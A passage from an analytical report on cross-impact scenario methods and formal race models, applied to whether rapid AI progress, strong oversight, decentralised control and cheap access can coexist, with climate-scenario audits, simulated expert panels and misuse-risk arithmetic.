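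The composite also fails by a wide margin. Even if all nine influences in the matrix were one point too pessimistic, its corrected totals for oversight and control would both be −1. The two stable worlds are more sensitive to the scores. If rapid progress hindered oversight by 1 and concentrated control promoted it by 2, the fast world would have strong oversight. The finding that the composite fails is therefore firmer than the description of the two stable worlds.

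Deleting influences can make the composite stable, but it takes five of the nine. In words, all of the following would have to become true:

- Strong oversight no longer slows progress, or else decentralised control no longer does.
- Rapid progress no longer outruns the inspectors.
- Large numbers of developers no longer make inspection harder.
- Rapid progress no longer concentrates control.
- Strong oversight no longer drives out small developers.

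Better inspection tools might achieve the second and third of these, and cheap compliance might achieve the last. Even then, the composite's states for pace, oversight and control would only tie with their alternatives. Eight of the sixteen combinations would be stable, and nothing would push the world towards the composite in particular.

Adding positive influences can do more than deleting existing ones. Three changes are enough if decentralised control promotes oversight by 3, strong oversight promotes decentralised control by 2 (perhaps because regulators make large firms share their infrastructure) and strong oversight stops slowing progress. Fewer changes would not work, because three descriptors fail and each needs at least one change.

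These changes also stabilise an unwanted combination of gradual progress, weak oversight, concentrated control and costly goods. Weimer-Jehle proves that this must happen in any matrix where reversing both the cause and the effect leaves the influence score unchanged. In such a matrix, if strong oversight and decentralised control reinforce each other, weak oversight and concentrated control do too.

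In practice, opposite states of a descriptor needn't have opposite effects. In Weimer-Jehle's example, Helen's opinion affects Nancy only when Helen agrees with the statement. Uneven scores can also represent the three-way conflict between rapid progress, strong oversight and decentralised control, which a consistency matrix could not record. Suppose rapid progress and decentralised control each hinder strong oversight by 1, while gradual progress and concentrated control each promote it by 2. Strong oversight has a total of −2 if progress is rapid and control is decentralised, and at least +1 otherwise. If nothing else affects these three descriptors, four combinations are stable, including every future with exactly two of the three goals but not the one with all three.

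Weimer-Jehle uses the same pattern of scores to build the logical operation AND, then proves that cross-impact balances can represent any system with a finite number of states, though complicated systems may need extra descriptors. A method based on pairs can therefore handle joint effects, provided the experts know about those effects and build them in. But any composite is stable under some matrix, so the method itself rules nothing out. The result is only as informative as the scores, whose reliability is a separate problem.

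### A model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied the method to the entire world. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the August 2025 version of its model. A polycrisis is a set of crises that worsen one another, such as a pandemic, a war and a rise in food prices. The model has eleven descriptors with 45 states in total, which form 4.05 million combinations. Five descriptors are social (economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology).

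The team spent about 18 months on preliminary work and then scored the influence that each state would have on every state of the other descriptors in 2040. This took 1,832 scores, the number that *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) gives for a later version with the same structure. The scores measure the team's confidence that an influence exists, not its strength, so a weak influence that everyone accepts can count for more than a strong one that is in doubt.

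Eleven combinations were stable. Nine of them are similar and form a group called Illiberal Decline, with low growth, conflict and high inequality. Another, Mad Max, is a worldwide collapse. The last, Hope, has strong democracy, little violence, low inequality, guided economic growth and breakthroughs in food and clean energy.

Hope is a composite future that passed the test. The team rated every state for human wellbeing from 0 to 4, and Hope has the highest-rated state for nine of the eleven descriptors. The exceptions are climate, where the world still warms by 2.5 to 4°C, and world order, where countries cooperate under common rules without the "thick global governance" that the team rates higher. In this model, no stable combination has the highest-rated state for all eleven, but Hope comes close.

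Hope also passes by a wider margin than the others. In the 2025 version, its chosen states beat the best alternative by at least 2 points on every descriptor, and Mad Max's by at least 1. All nine Illiberal Decline futures have at least one tie, so a one-point change could make any of them unstable. However, the model has so many similar futures that others might take their place.

### Information technology in the Cascade model

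None of the model's states includes AI by name. The closest descriptor, information technology, has three states: limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. The table shows the total weight of each in the 2025 results.

| Rollout | Stable futures | Combinations that end in them |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 4, all Illiberal Decline | 2,688,825 |
| Limited | 4, including Mad Max | 718,712 |
| Managed | 3, including Hope | 182,716 |

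The weights total about 3.59 million. The other 460,000 or so combinations presumably end in cycles, since the team used the global rule.

Managed rollout is part of Hope but is far from enough to bring it about. About 94% of the combinations that end with managed rollout lead to one of two bleak futures, a strong autocracy or an illiberal democracy, both with international war, low growth and high inequality. Governments at war may well control technology, though not for the public's benefit. Anyone who wants strong oversight should therefore also specify who does the overseeing. The four-goal example requires only that the overseers be independent of the developers.

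The model can't test the four AI goals directly. Managed rollout roughly corresponds to strong oversight, but the model has no descriptors for how fast AI improves, how many organisations can build it or what it costs.

### How large is Hope?

The size of Hope's basin, the set of combinations that end there, has varied a great deal. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a November 2025 talk by Homer-Dixon, put it at about 100,000 combinations. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) presents newer results from August 2026.

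| Results | Stable futures | Basin of Hope | Basin of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 11,118 | 539,844 |
| November 2025 | 11 | About 100,000 | About 500,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | 51,733 | 688,451 |
| August 2026 | 10 | About 67,000 | 677,000 |

Part of the variation may come from the succession rule, which Homer-Dixon said in the talk affects outcomes. The April 2026 version changes one descriptor at a time and allows only realistic moves. The burden of disease, for example, can't jump from high to low without passing through medium. The team had also revised the model in the meantime, so the figures don't isolate the rule's effect. The number of stable futures hardly changed, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the rule.

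Basin size is a poor guide to probability because it counts every starting combination equally, including many that nobody expects, while the real world has only one starting point. According to Homer-Dixon's August 2026 results, the present world would drift into a future called Deterioration, whose basin has about 1.8 million combinations, unless people intervene. Distance is more useful to someone who wants to change course. The team counts the steps between today's world and combinations inside Hope's basin, and in April 2026 it found a combination only two material and two social steps away. From there, the model's influences would lead to Hope without further intervention.

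The search also shows which features people need to secure early. In the talk, Homer-Dixon reported finding no route to Hope without democracy. The same search could show which of the four AI goals must come first, if a matrix existed in which all four were stable.

Hope follows from the scores that Homer-Dixon's team assigned, and different scores could remove it or add a better future, so Homer-Dixon's description of it as "neither speculative nor aspirational" is too strong. The team did test one other set of scores, in a matrix written by Anthropic's Claude. That matrix produced six stable futures, one of them nearly identical to Hope.

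### Matrices that change over time

An ordinary cross-impact matrix describes influences at one time. The steps in succession have no dates, and Homer-Dixon calls succession only "an analogue of time". This is a serious limit for AI, because an influence such as the difficulty of inspecting many developers could weaken within a few years.

*How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) adapts cross-impact balances to trends that don't follow a straight line. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) explains how this dynamic version works. The analyst finds the stable combinations for the first period and checks whether any descriptor has crossed a threshold. If one has, the experts write a new matrix for the next period. The results form a tree, and each path from root to tip is a possible history.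 The drawback is that the analyst must solve the earlier periods to learn which matrices the later ones need, and so has to consult the experts repeatedly.

Zhao's alternative is to write one matrix for each period at the start, find the stable combination with the largest weight in each, and join these into a chain. This needs fewer meetings, but Zhao points out that a symmetrical matrix gives the best and worst futures equal weight, so the chain may jump from one extreme to the other. The four-goal matrix has this problem, since the fast and slow worlds both have a weight of 4. Zhao suggests that analysts add their own weights or have experts vote. More seriously, the combination chosen for each period doesn't depend on the one before, so a chain could move from the fast world to the slow world with no explanation of how the leading firms lost their lead.

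The outcome can depend on the starting point. Suppose the original scores hold until 2030 and the composite becomes the fast world. Better tools and new laws then bring about the three changes that make the composite stable. The fast world is also stable under the new scores, so it persists. Few developers remain to provide outside scrutiny, and weak regulators don't force anyone to share infrastructure. The same reforms would have preserved the composite if they had come while all four goals still held.

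### Shocks and uncertain scores

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, extends the method to disruptions. It keeps four sources of variation apart, so that analysts can see *why* futures differ:

- A one-off shock hits much harder in one period than in the others.
- Alternative matrices stand for different views of how the world works.
- Uncertain scores vary at random around the experts' estimates, more widely where the experts were less confident and in later periods.
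- Ordinary random disturbances provide a baseline for comparison.

Ross also measures how far a combination is from stability at each step. The margin is the smallest lead of any chosen state over its best alternative, and it is negative when a chosen state scores below that alternative. The composite has a margin of −6 because strong oversight scores −3 and weak oversight scores +3, while the fast and slow worlds both have a margin of +2. A path's total burden is the sum of its shortfalls over all periods.

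Ross's example is about reducing carbon emissions between 2025 and 2050. It has fifteen descriptors with three states each and uses scores from *AI-Simulated Expert Panels*, a study that used an AI model in place of experts. The program ran each type of test 500 times. In most tests, few or no runs ended with high emissions, but 2.8% did when the scores were uncertain. That outcome would have been easy to overlook with a single matrix of best guesses. In the test with a one-off shock, the world was out of balance, in a combination of states that wouldn't last, in 43% of periods on average. This was partly because the program limited the number of adjustments within each period.

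Ross warns against treating such runs as forecasts. They put expert judgment through a series of steps that nobody has checked against data. The 2.8% is a share of simulated runs under chosen settings, not the probability of high emissions. The listed comparison between alternative matrices also doesn't isolate the effect of the matrix, because Ross changed the size of the shocks at the same time.

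One can run a simple shock test by hand on the composite after the three changes that make it stable. Each test switches one descriptor to its other state and then applies the local rule. The composite recovers only from a rise in prices. If progress slows, goods become costly and the slow world follows. If control becomes concentrated, oversight weakens and the fast world follows. If oversight fails, control becomes concentrated before oversight can recover, which also leads to the fast world.

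## How far the methods can be trusted

Researchers can test the methods used to reach conclusions about AI in 2035, even though they cannot yet compare those conclusions with what happens. They can check whether published scenarios are consistent with their writers' assumptions, whether two groups of experts reach the same result, and whether a small change to the model alters the result. Most of these checks come from climate and energy research, where researchers have used scenarios for longer than in AI policy.

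### An audit of the climate panel's scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* groups them under four storylines. A1 is a rich, fast-growing world whose population peaks and then falls. A2 is a divided world with a steadily growing population. B1 has the same population as A1 but moves towards services and clean technology, and B2 relies on local solutions. The report also splits A1 by energy source, with A1FI running on fossil fuels and A1T mostly on other sources. The IPCC called its illustrative scenarios "equally sound".

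Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested the IPCC's scenarios with cross-impact balances, which look for self-sustaining combinations of developments. They took their assumptions about how one development affects another from the IPCC report itself, so they were testing whether the scenarios fitted the reasoning behind them. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. They also found a considerable number of fully consistent futures that the IPCC had left out, and concluded that the published set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development.

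Schweizer's earlier account of the same work, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, is more detailed. Some scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable worlds that could only be transitional. The neglected carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly higher than any in the IPCC report, were perfectly consistent and remained so when Schweizer varied the judgments.

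A1T is the published scenario most like a composite future, since it combines rapid growth in wealth with very low emissions. It became much more consistent when Schweizer gave worldwide environmental policy a stronger influence on energy systems. The IPCC's scenarios assume no new climate policies, so A1T leaves out one of the things most likely to produce a rich, clean world. GO-Science's AI scenarios similarly leave out new action by the UK government. Schweizer recommended treating energy and emissions policy as descriptors in their own right.

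The approval process also shaped the set of scenarios. At the Kathmandu session that approved the report's summary in March 2000, the IPCC merged two fossil-heavy versions of A1, one based on coal and the other on oil and gas, into A1FI. The six scenarios most readers saw therefore included no separate coal future, although no consistency test had ruled one out.

Schweizer noted that real emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, which seemed to support the concern raised in the audit about carbon-intensive futures. But global emissions have grown much more slowly since the early 2010s. This doesn't contradict the audit, because a future can be stable in the matrix and still not happen. The audit is good evidence that skilled writers working by intuition miss consistent futures, but it can't show whether the influences assumed in the matrix were correct.

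Replying to the audit in *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) judged that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. The paper also warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix affect the results, and that the formal procedure hides this.

### Two panels of experts

Climate researchers used the method on the next round of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, this time while the scenarios were still being developed. They invited 74 experts to choose the most important factors, and 25 replied in time. This produced a list of 13 descriptors, including income per person, extreme poverty, quality of governance and innovation capacity. Each descriptor has three possible states, which makes 1,594,323 combinations and requires 1,404 influence scores.

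Nineteen experts each supplied between 108 and 216 scores in fields they knew, and those who attended a workshop gave 108 in an hour or less. Because several experts had often judged the same descriptor, the researchers could form two panels, A and B, and run the whole analysis twice. Each time they kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, about one in 1,600, and sorted them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate.

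In both panels' results, the difficulty of cutting emissions and the difficulty of adapting usually rose and fell together. For panel A, both were low, both medium or both high in 850 of the 1,000 combinations. Both panels also linked poor governance to difficult adaptation. They disagreed about high innovation, which panel A linked to easier emissions cuts but not necessarily to easier adaptation. A composite whose result depends on one descriptor, as it did on innovation here, could therefore pass with one group of experts and fail with another.

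The results also depended on the researchers' choices. They left the share of people living on coasts out of their measure of adaptation. Including it moved combinations from the two groups where adaptation was easy to the group where everything was hard, a shift they regarded as an artefact. Giving some descriptors more weight than others also changed how they classified the combinations.

Two panels working separately reveal disagreements that a single meeting can hide. When a group has to agree on one score, that score may be a majority vote or the opinion of its most powerful member. Some energy researchers therefore run a separate analysis for each dissenting worldview. For the four goals, people who trust openness and people who fear it could fill in separate matrices. If the composite failed in both, the result would be more informative than a failure in one matrix of compromise scores.

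### One more descriptor

The four-goal example shows how much an extra descriptor can change. In the illustrative cross-impact matrix, the composite totals −1 for pace, −3 for oversight and −3 for control, so it fails on all three. Suppose we add a fifth descriptor, inspection tools, which can be good or poor, and good tools promote strong oversight by 3. They also promote decentralised control by 3, because governments no longer need to keep the number of developers small, and rapid progress by 1, because checks take less time. Poor tools have the opposite effects, and nothing in the model affects the tools.

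The original scores are unchanged, but with good tools the three totals rise to 0. The chosen states now tie with their alternatives, and the composite passes.

| | Good tools | Poor tools |
|---|---|---|
| Composite's totals for pace, oversight and control | 0, 0, 0 | −2, −6, −6 |
| Stable combinations of the four goals | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Is the composite stable? | Yes, by ties | No |
| Is the fast world stable? | No | Yes |
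| Is the slow world stable? | Yes | No |

The new scores are invented, like the old ones, and experts might well give good tools less influence. But a finding that a combination is unstable always depends on which descriptors are included. Someone who wants to show that a composite could be stable should look for a missing descriptor, as Schweizer did with environmental policy.

Rewording a state can have less effect. Suppose control counted as decentralised when many organisations could run models near the frontier, even if few could build or alter them. The computing power of rich firms would then matter less, and an expert might change the influence of rapid progress on decentralised control from −2 to 0. The composite's total for control would rise from −3 to −1, but the composite would still fail.

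### Crowds and simulated experts

Large matrices take so much expert time that researchers have looked for other sources of judgments. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* applies pooled judgments to the spread of renewable energy. The method reduces a long list of factors to a manageable number, then uses cross-impact balances to find consistent scenarios. The study's best, base and worst cases differ in how much people value renewable energy, how much they know about it and how much support they perceive.

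The main argument for pooling scores is that it should dilute one person's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that most contributors share. A set of futures that runs from worst to best is also little help to someone who wants to mix features, since it mainly shows good features occurring together. If contributors simply assume that good features go together, pooling their scores will reproduce that assumption.

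*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* goes further and replaces the experts. Andrew Ross, of the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, and Alan Ross, of Google, had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The five covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European context. The simulated workshop had five phases:

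1. Agree on the scope.
2. Choose the descriptors.
3. Define the states of each.
4. Score every influence and rate the panel's confidence in it from 1 to 5.
5. Set the starting point in 2025 and any special rules.

The experts had instructions to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. For each item, every expert stated a position, and the panel recorded any dissent and then had to settle on one answer. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which makes 1,890 scores. A computer then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, drawing each score at random around the panel's estimate, with more variation where the panel was less confident.

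The panel also added an effect that involves three descriptors. Issuing permits quickly does more to strengthen the electricity grid when public acceptance is high. A simulated panel can therefore include joint effects that pairwise judgments miss, at least when someone has already described them.

The same model next played ten stakeholders, such as industry, unions and households, who compared four of the paths and chose one. Finally, it played three modelling specialists, who turned that path into numbers such as a carbon price.

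Ross and Ross claim that such a panel can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost per run. This would help regions that can't afford to convene experts. The transcripts total more than 250,000 words, so a reader can trace the stated argument for any score, which few human workshops allow. The study doesn't compare the panel with a human panel or with one run on another model. It shows that a language model can complete the whole exercise, but not whether its scores are as good as those of experts.

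Parts of the result also came from the set-up. The stakeholders were prompted to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to justify any exception, so their choice of a net-zero path is weak evidence about the merits of the alternatives. In that path, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random change in the simulation, not because of another descriptor's influence. Anyone who uses a simulated panel to test an AI wish list would need to check which parts of the story came from the matrix, which from chance and which from the prompt.

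The Cascade Institute came closer to comparing AI with people when it tested its world model with a matrix written by Claude. Claude's matrix and the human team's largely agreed on one good future, Hope, but the human team's had about twice as many stable futures.

### When all the experts share a view

Five characters played by one model are much less informative than five independent experts. Suppose that every expert's scores have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n such experts is only as accurate as the average of

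n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, five experts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.25. The value of 0.8 is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for panels of this kind. Repeating the exercise thousands of times would give a narrow range of results around the shared error.

Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts. This would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. The confidence ratings have the same weakness. If a model is sure of something widely believed but false, the simulation will barely vary the score based on it.

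GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both believe that open models weaken oversight. A language model's training data presumably includes many arguments for this, so simulated panels are likely to share the belief. If it's wrong, or becomes wrong when inspection tools improve, every panel may reject the composite for the same mistaken reason, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Shared views can also let a bad combination through, for example when popular writing describes two features together so often that nobody asks how they would coexist.

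Simulated panels make one remedy easy to apply. A researcher can instruct some of the panels to argue from a minority position, fill in a matrix for each panel, and see which verdicts hold in every matrix. Those verdicts don't depend on which known opinion is right, but they may still depend on something that nobody has thought of or written down.

### Consistent scenarios or different ones

Ross reports that Salo and colleagues criticize the goal of consistency itself, because consistency rules may admit very few scenarios or none. Ross, who uses the method, warns that experts' estimates of how strongly one thing affects another are not measurements of the effect, and that some researchers have used the results to judge policies when the scores can't support such conclusions. Ross also cites Rosen (2025) to support the view that a single central path, or a single band around it, is often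 not enough to guide decisions.

Advocates of diversity analysis argue that scenarios should be chosen for how much they differ from one another, because their purpose is to broaden people's thinking and consistent futures can be very alike. For example, nine of the eleven stable futures in the Cascade Institute's model in 2025 were versions of Illiberal Decline. Some researchers who study large social transitions add that change comes from inconsistencies, so a slightly inconsistent combination may describe a changing society better than a stable combination does.

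Defenders of consistency reply that a diverse set of scenarios can include worlds that could never exist, and that calculation alone won't expose them. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025), of Tsinghua University and University College London, make this case for energy models in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*. A model can produce coherent numbers from assumptions that clash, such as a rapid switch to electric transport and heating without the power grid to supply it. They propose screening the assumptions before running the model. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it on actual scenarios. They accept that a consistent scenario may still be unlikely, and that the results depend on the choice of descriptors and on the experts' judgments.

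A few project teams compared scenarios written by intuition with those from cross-impact balances, and the latter generally included futures that the writers had overlooked. Teams may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, so these results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

A related dispute is about whether to choose an outcome before working out what kind of society could produce it. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, a critique published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects to this order in ScenarioMIP, the project that designs emissions scenarios for climate models. The project's 2024 proposal, it argues, chose levels of warming influence for 2100 first and left others to find out later whether any plausible society would produce them. Climate researchers work in this order so that physical and social scientists can work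 at the same time. Wish lists for AI also start with the outcome, and the society that could sustain it comes later, if at all.

The number of scenarios that share a feature is poor evidence of how likely that feature is. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) describes collections of climate scenarios as "an unstructured, serendipitous collection of evidence", though climate bodies often use statistics from them. It proposes weighting the scenarios instead of counting each one equally. Counting surviving AI futures has the same problem, as the Centre's 210 combinations showed.

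Seeve and Vilkkumaa's procedure combines consistency and diversity by keeping the most consistent combinations and then picking a varied group from them. A more promising approach for wish lists, used with cross-impact balances, is to let people describe the future they want without worrying about consistency, and then have analysts use the matrix to find the obstacles. In the four-goal example, this yields a list of work to do on pace, oversight and control, whereas a simple filter would have discarded the composite.

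### Passing the impossible and rejecting the possible

A screening method can pass a combination that could never exist or reject one that could. Pairwise screening is much more prone to the second mistake, because a combination contains many pairs and wrongly rejecting any one of them rejects the whole combination.

Suppose all the goals on a wish list can coexist, but raters wrongly reject each pair with a fixed probability, independently of the other pairs. The table gives the chance that they reject the whole list.

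| Goals | Pairs | 2% error per pair | 5% error per pair | 10% error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| 6 | 15 | 26% | 54% | 79% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | 90% | 99% |

Now suppose that four goals can't coexist because one pair is incompatible. If raters misjudge compatible and incompatible pairs at the same 10% rate, they pass this list only when they miss the bad pair and accept the other five, which happens about 6% of the time. But if the conflict appears only when three goals are combined, every pair is compatible, so the list passes 53% of the time, as often as a sound one.

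Having three people rate each pair and taking the majority view cuts a 10% error to about 3%. The chance of wrongly rejecting four compatible goals then falls from 47% to 16%. This works only if the three make independent mistakes, so three copies of one language model would help much less.

When people screen combinations of desired features, wrongly rejecting a possible future is usually a worse mistake than passing an impossible one. An impossible combination that passes will be examined more closely, so someone may still find the flaw, but a good future that is rejected gets no further study, and nobody learns what it would have taken to reach it. Further study also takes few resources. If it uses a thousandth of what the future would be worth, and could settle whether the future is possible and help people reach it, it is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only slightly above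 one in a thousand.

Raters can guard against this mistake by looking for reasons to doubt a rejection before making it. Schweizer used a similar technique to estimate American electricity demand in 2050, collecting reasons why it might be very high or very low. Electric cars alone could add about 40% to a simple projection, while greater efficiency could avoid about 40% of expected demand. The resulting range was much wider than in official projections, which looked only as far as 2030. Schweizer attributed the difference to visions of the future that resemble present trends too closely. Raters inclined to reject the combination of strong oversight and decentralised control could first try to write a paragraph in which both hold, and reject the pair only if they fail.

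Wrongly concluding that two features can coexist does more harm once people act on the conclusion. If a government allows the release of a powerful open-weight model because a matrix wrongly indicated that oversight would be adequate, nobody can recall the copies. A lenient test is therefore suitable for deciding which futures to study, but decisions about irreversible steps towards them need a much stricter one.

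## Formal models and arguments about which goals conflict

A score of −2 in a cross-impact matrix means that someone expects one goal to hinder another. Anyone building a formal model has to state who chooses what, what they gain and what happens as a result. Readers can then look for the premise that would have to be false for both goals to be met.

### Rapid growth and strong oversight

Competition gives developers a reason to neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how strong that reason is in a race with simple rules:

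1. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

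Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so

P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies the formulas for this case and two others to teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, which means that capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

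| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

In this model, danger increases with the number of rival teams and with how much the teams know about capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and two equally capable teams take almost no precautions.

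In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. This partly fits the model, in which a trailing team can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader.

In all three columns, the most capable team wins. It would also win if inspectors made every team take full precautions, which would remove the risk entirely, so the teams gain nothing by taking these risks. Oversight cannot cause delays in this model because the model does not include time. The model shows how dangerous competition can be without oversight, but not whether oversight slows progress.

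*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds timing by modeling a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, while labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

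A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. With N labs, the minimum reduction in cumulative hazard is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (0.5). For three labs this comes to about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the minimum is only r, or 0.25%. The difference has two causes. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. Under a common rule nobody gets ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed.

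| Arrangement | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8%, but the gain is much smaller.

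In Gan's model, strong oversight rules out the fastest possible growth but still allows growth that most people would call rapid. With strong oversight, going from automated programming to superhuman science takes 69 months, or just under six years. That easily counts as rapid in the four-goal example, which asks only for large gains from year to year.

Delay helps in this model only because safety researchers learn something every month. When Gan sets that learning to zero, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. People who doubt that safety research makes steady progress therefore have a reason to reject the result, whatever they think about competition.

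The kind of oversight also matters. If every lab must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but can still choose its speed, the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. The same share under a common rule brings the risk down to about 4%. Gan applies this to the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers audits but not speed. If a single lab adopts the common rule's research share on its own, the industry gets only 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring.

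In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it, so labs cannot reward or punish one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm is above it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back together. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

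From a tie at the threshold, holding back together pays both firms better than racing together if the effective yearly risk from racing exceeds

(1 − g) × (growth rate of profits when both race)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. As an illustration, if profits would grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half of top speed, the cutoff is a 10% risk of disaster per year. Self-interest can therefore replace some oversight, but only if the danger is large and the firms believe that it is.

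Secrecy undermines this kind of restraint because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can instead make a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take more risk. Firms that develop AI for years are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so openness about internal capabilities looks helpful on balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy. If so, a race can deprive firms of the information about each other that they would need to stop it. The paper also argues that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

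A different reply to the race models is that safety can speed up growth, because customers avoid products they don't trust. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but with some probability the public discovers that a team has ignored safety, and that team earns nothing from the round. Suppose ignoring safety doubles a team's speed. Against one careful rival, its market share rises from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, ignoring safety earns more on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in four.

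According to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), commercial incentives will likely have a large effect on how AI capabilities develop and spread, so it matters what customers will pay for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, which suggests that more reliable systems could spread faster there. But customers mainly punish failures that hurt them. A hospital will reject a model that gives wrong doses, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that strangers can't use to design a weapon.

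Commercial rewards for safety can also work against decentralised control. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how much an AI provider and its client firms spend on safety, and considers cases where investment above some threshold drives competitors out of the market. Products could then become safer while fewer firms make them.

### Decentralised control and strong oversight

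The usual argument for restricting access to powerful AI comes from a short formula. Suppose that N people or organisations hold a dangerous model, and each would misuse it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

P(at least one misuse) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second column of the table uses p = 0.001. The third column drops the assumption of independence, as explained below. The last column gives the value of p that would keep the chance of any misuse at 1% if holders were independent.

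| Holders | Independent holders | Holders with a shared cause | p needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

Independence is a strong assumption, because all the holders have the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone can turn this model into a serious weapon, and that if they can, each holder has a 1% chance of doing so. Each holder's overall probability of misuse is still 0.001, but for 1,000 holders the chance of at least one misuse falls from 63% to 10%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the expected number of misuses is still one. In the 10% of futures where someone can turn the model into a weapon, there would be about ten misuses.

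If all we know is that each holder's probability of misuse is 0.001, the chance of at least one misuse among 1,000 holders could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. For ten holders it cannot exceed 1%. The case for restricting access therefore rests partly on uncertainty, because a small probability per holder guarantees a low overall risk when there are few holders but not when there are many.

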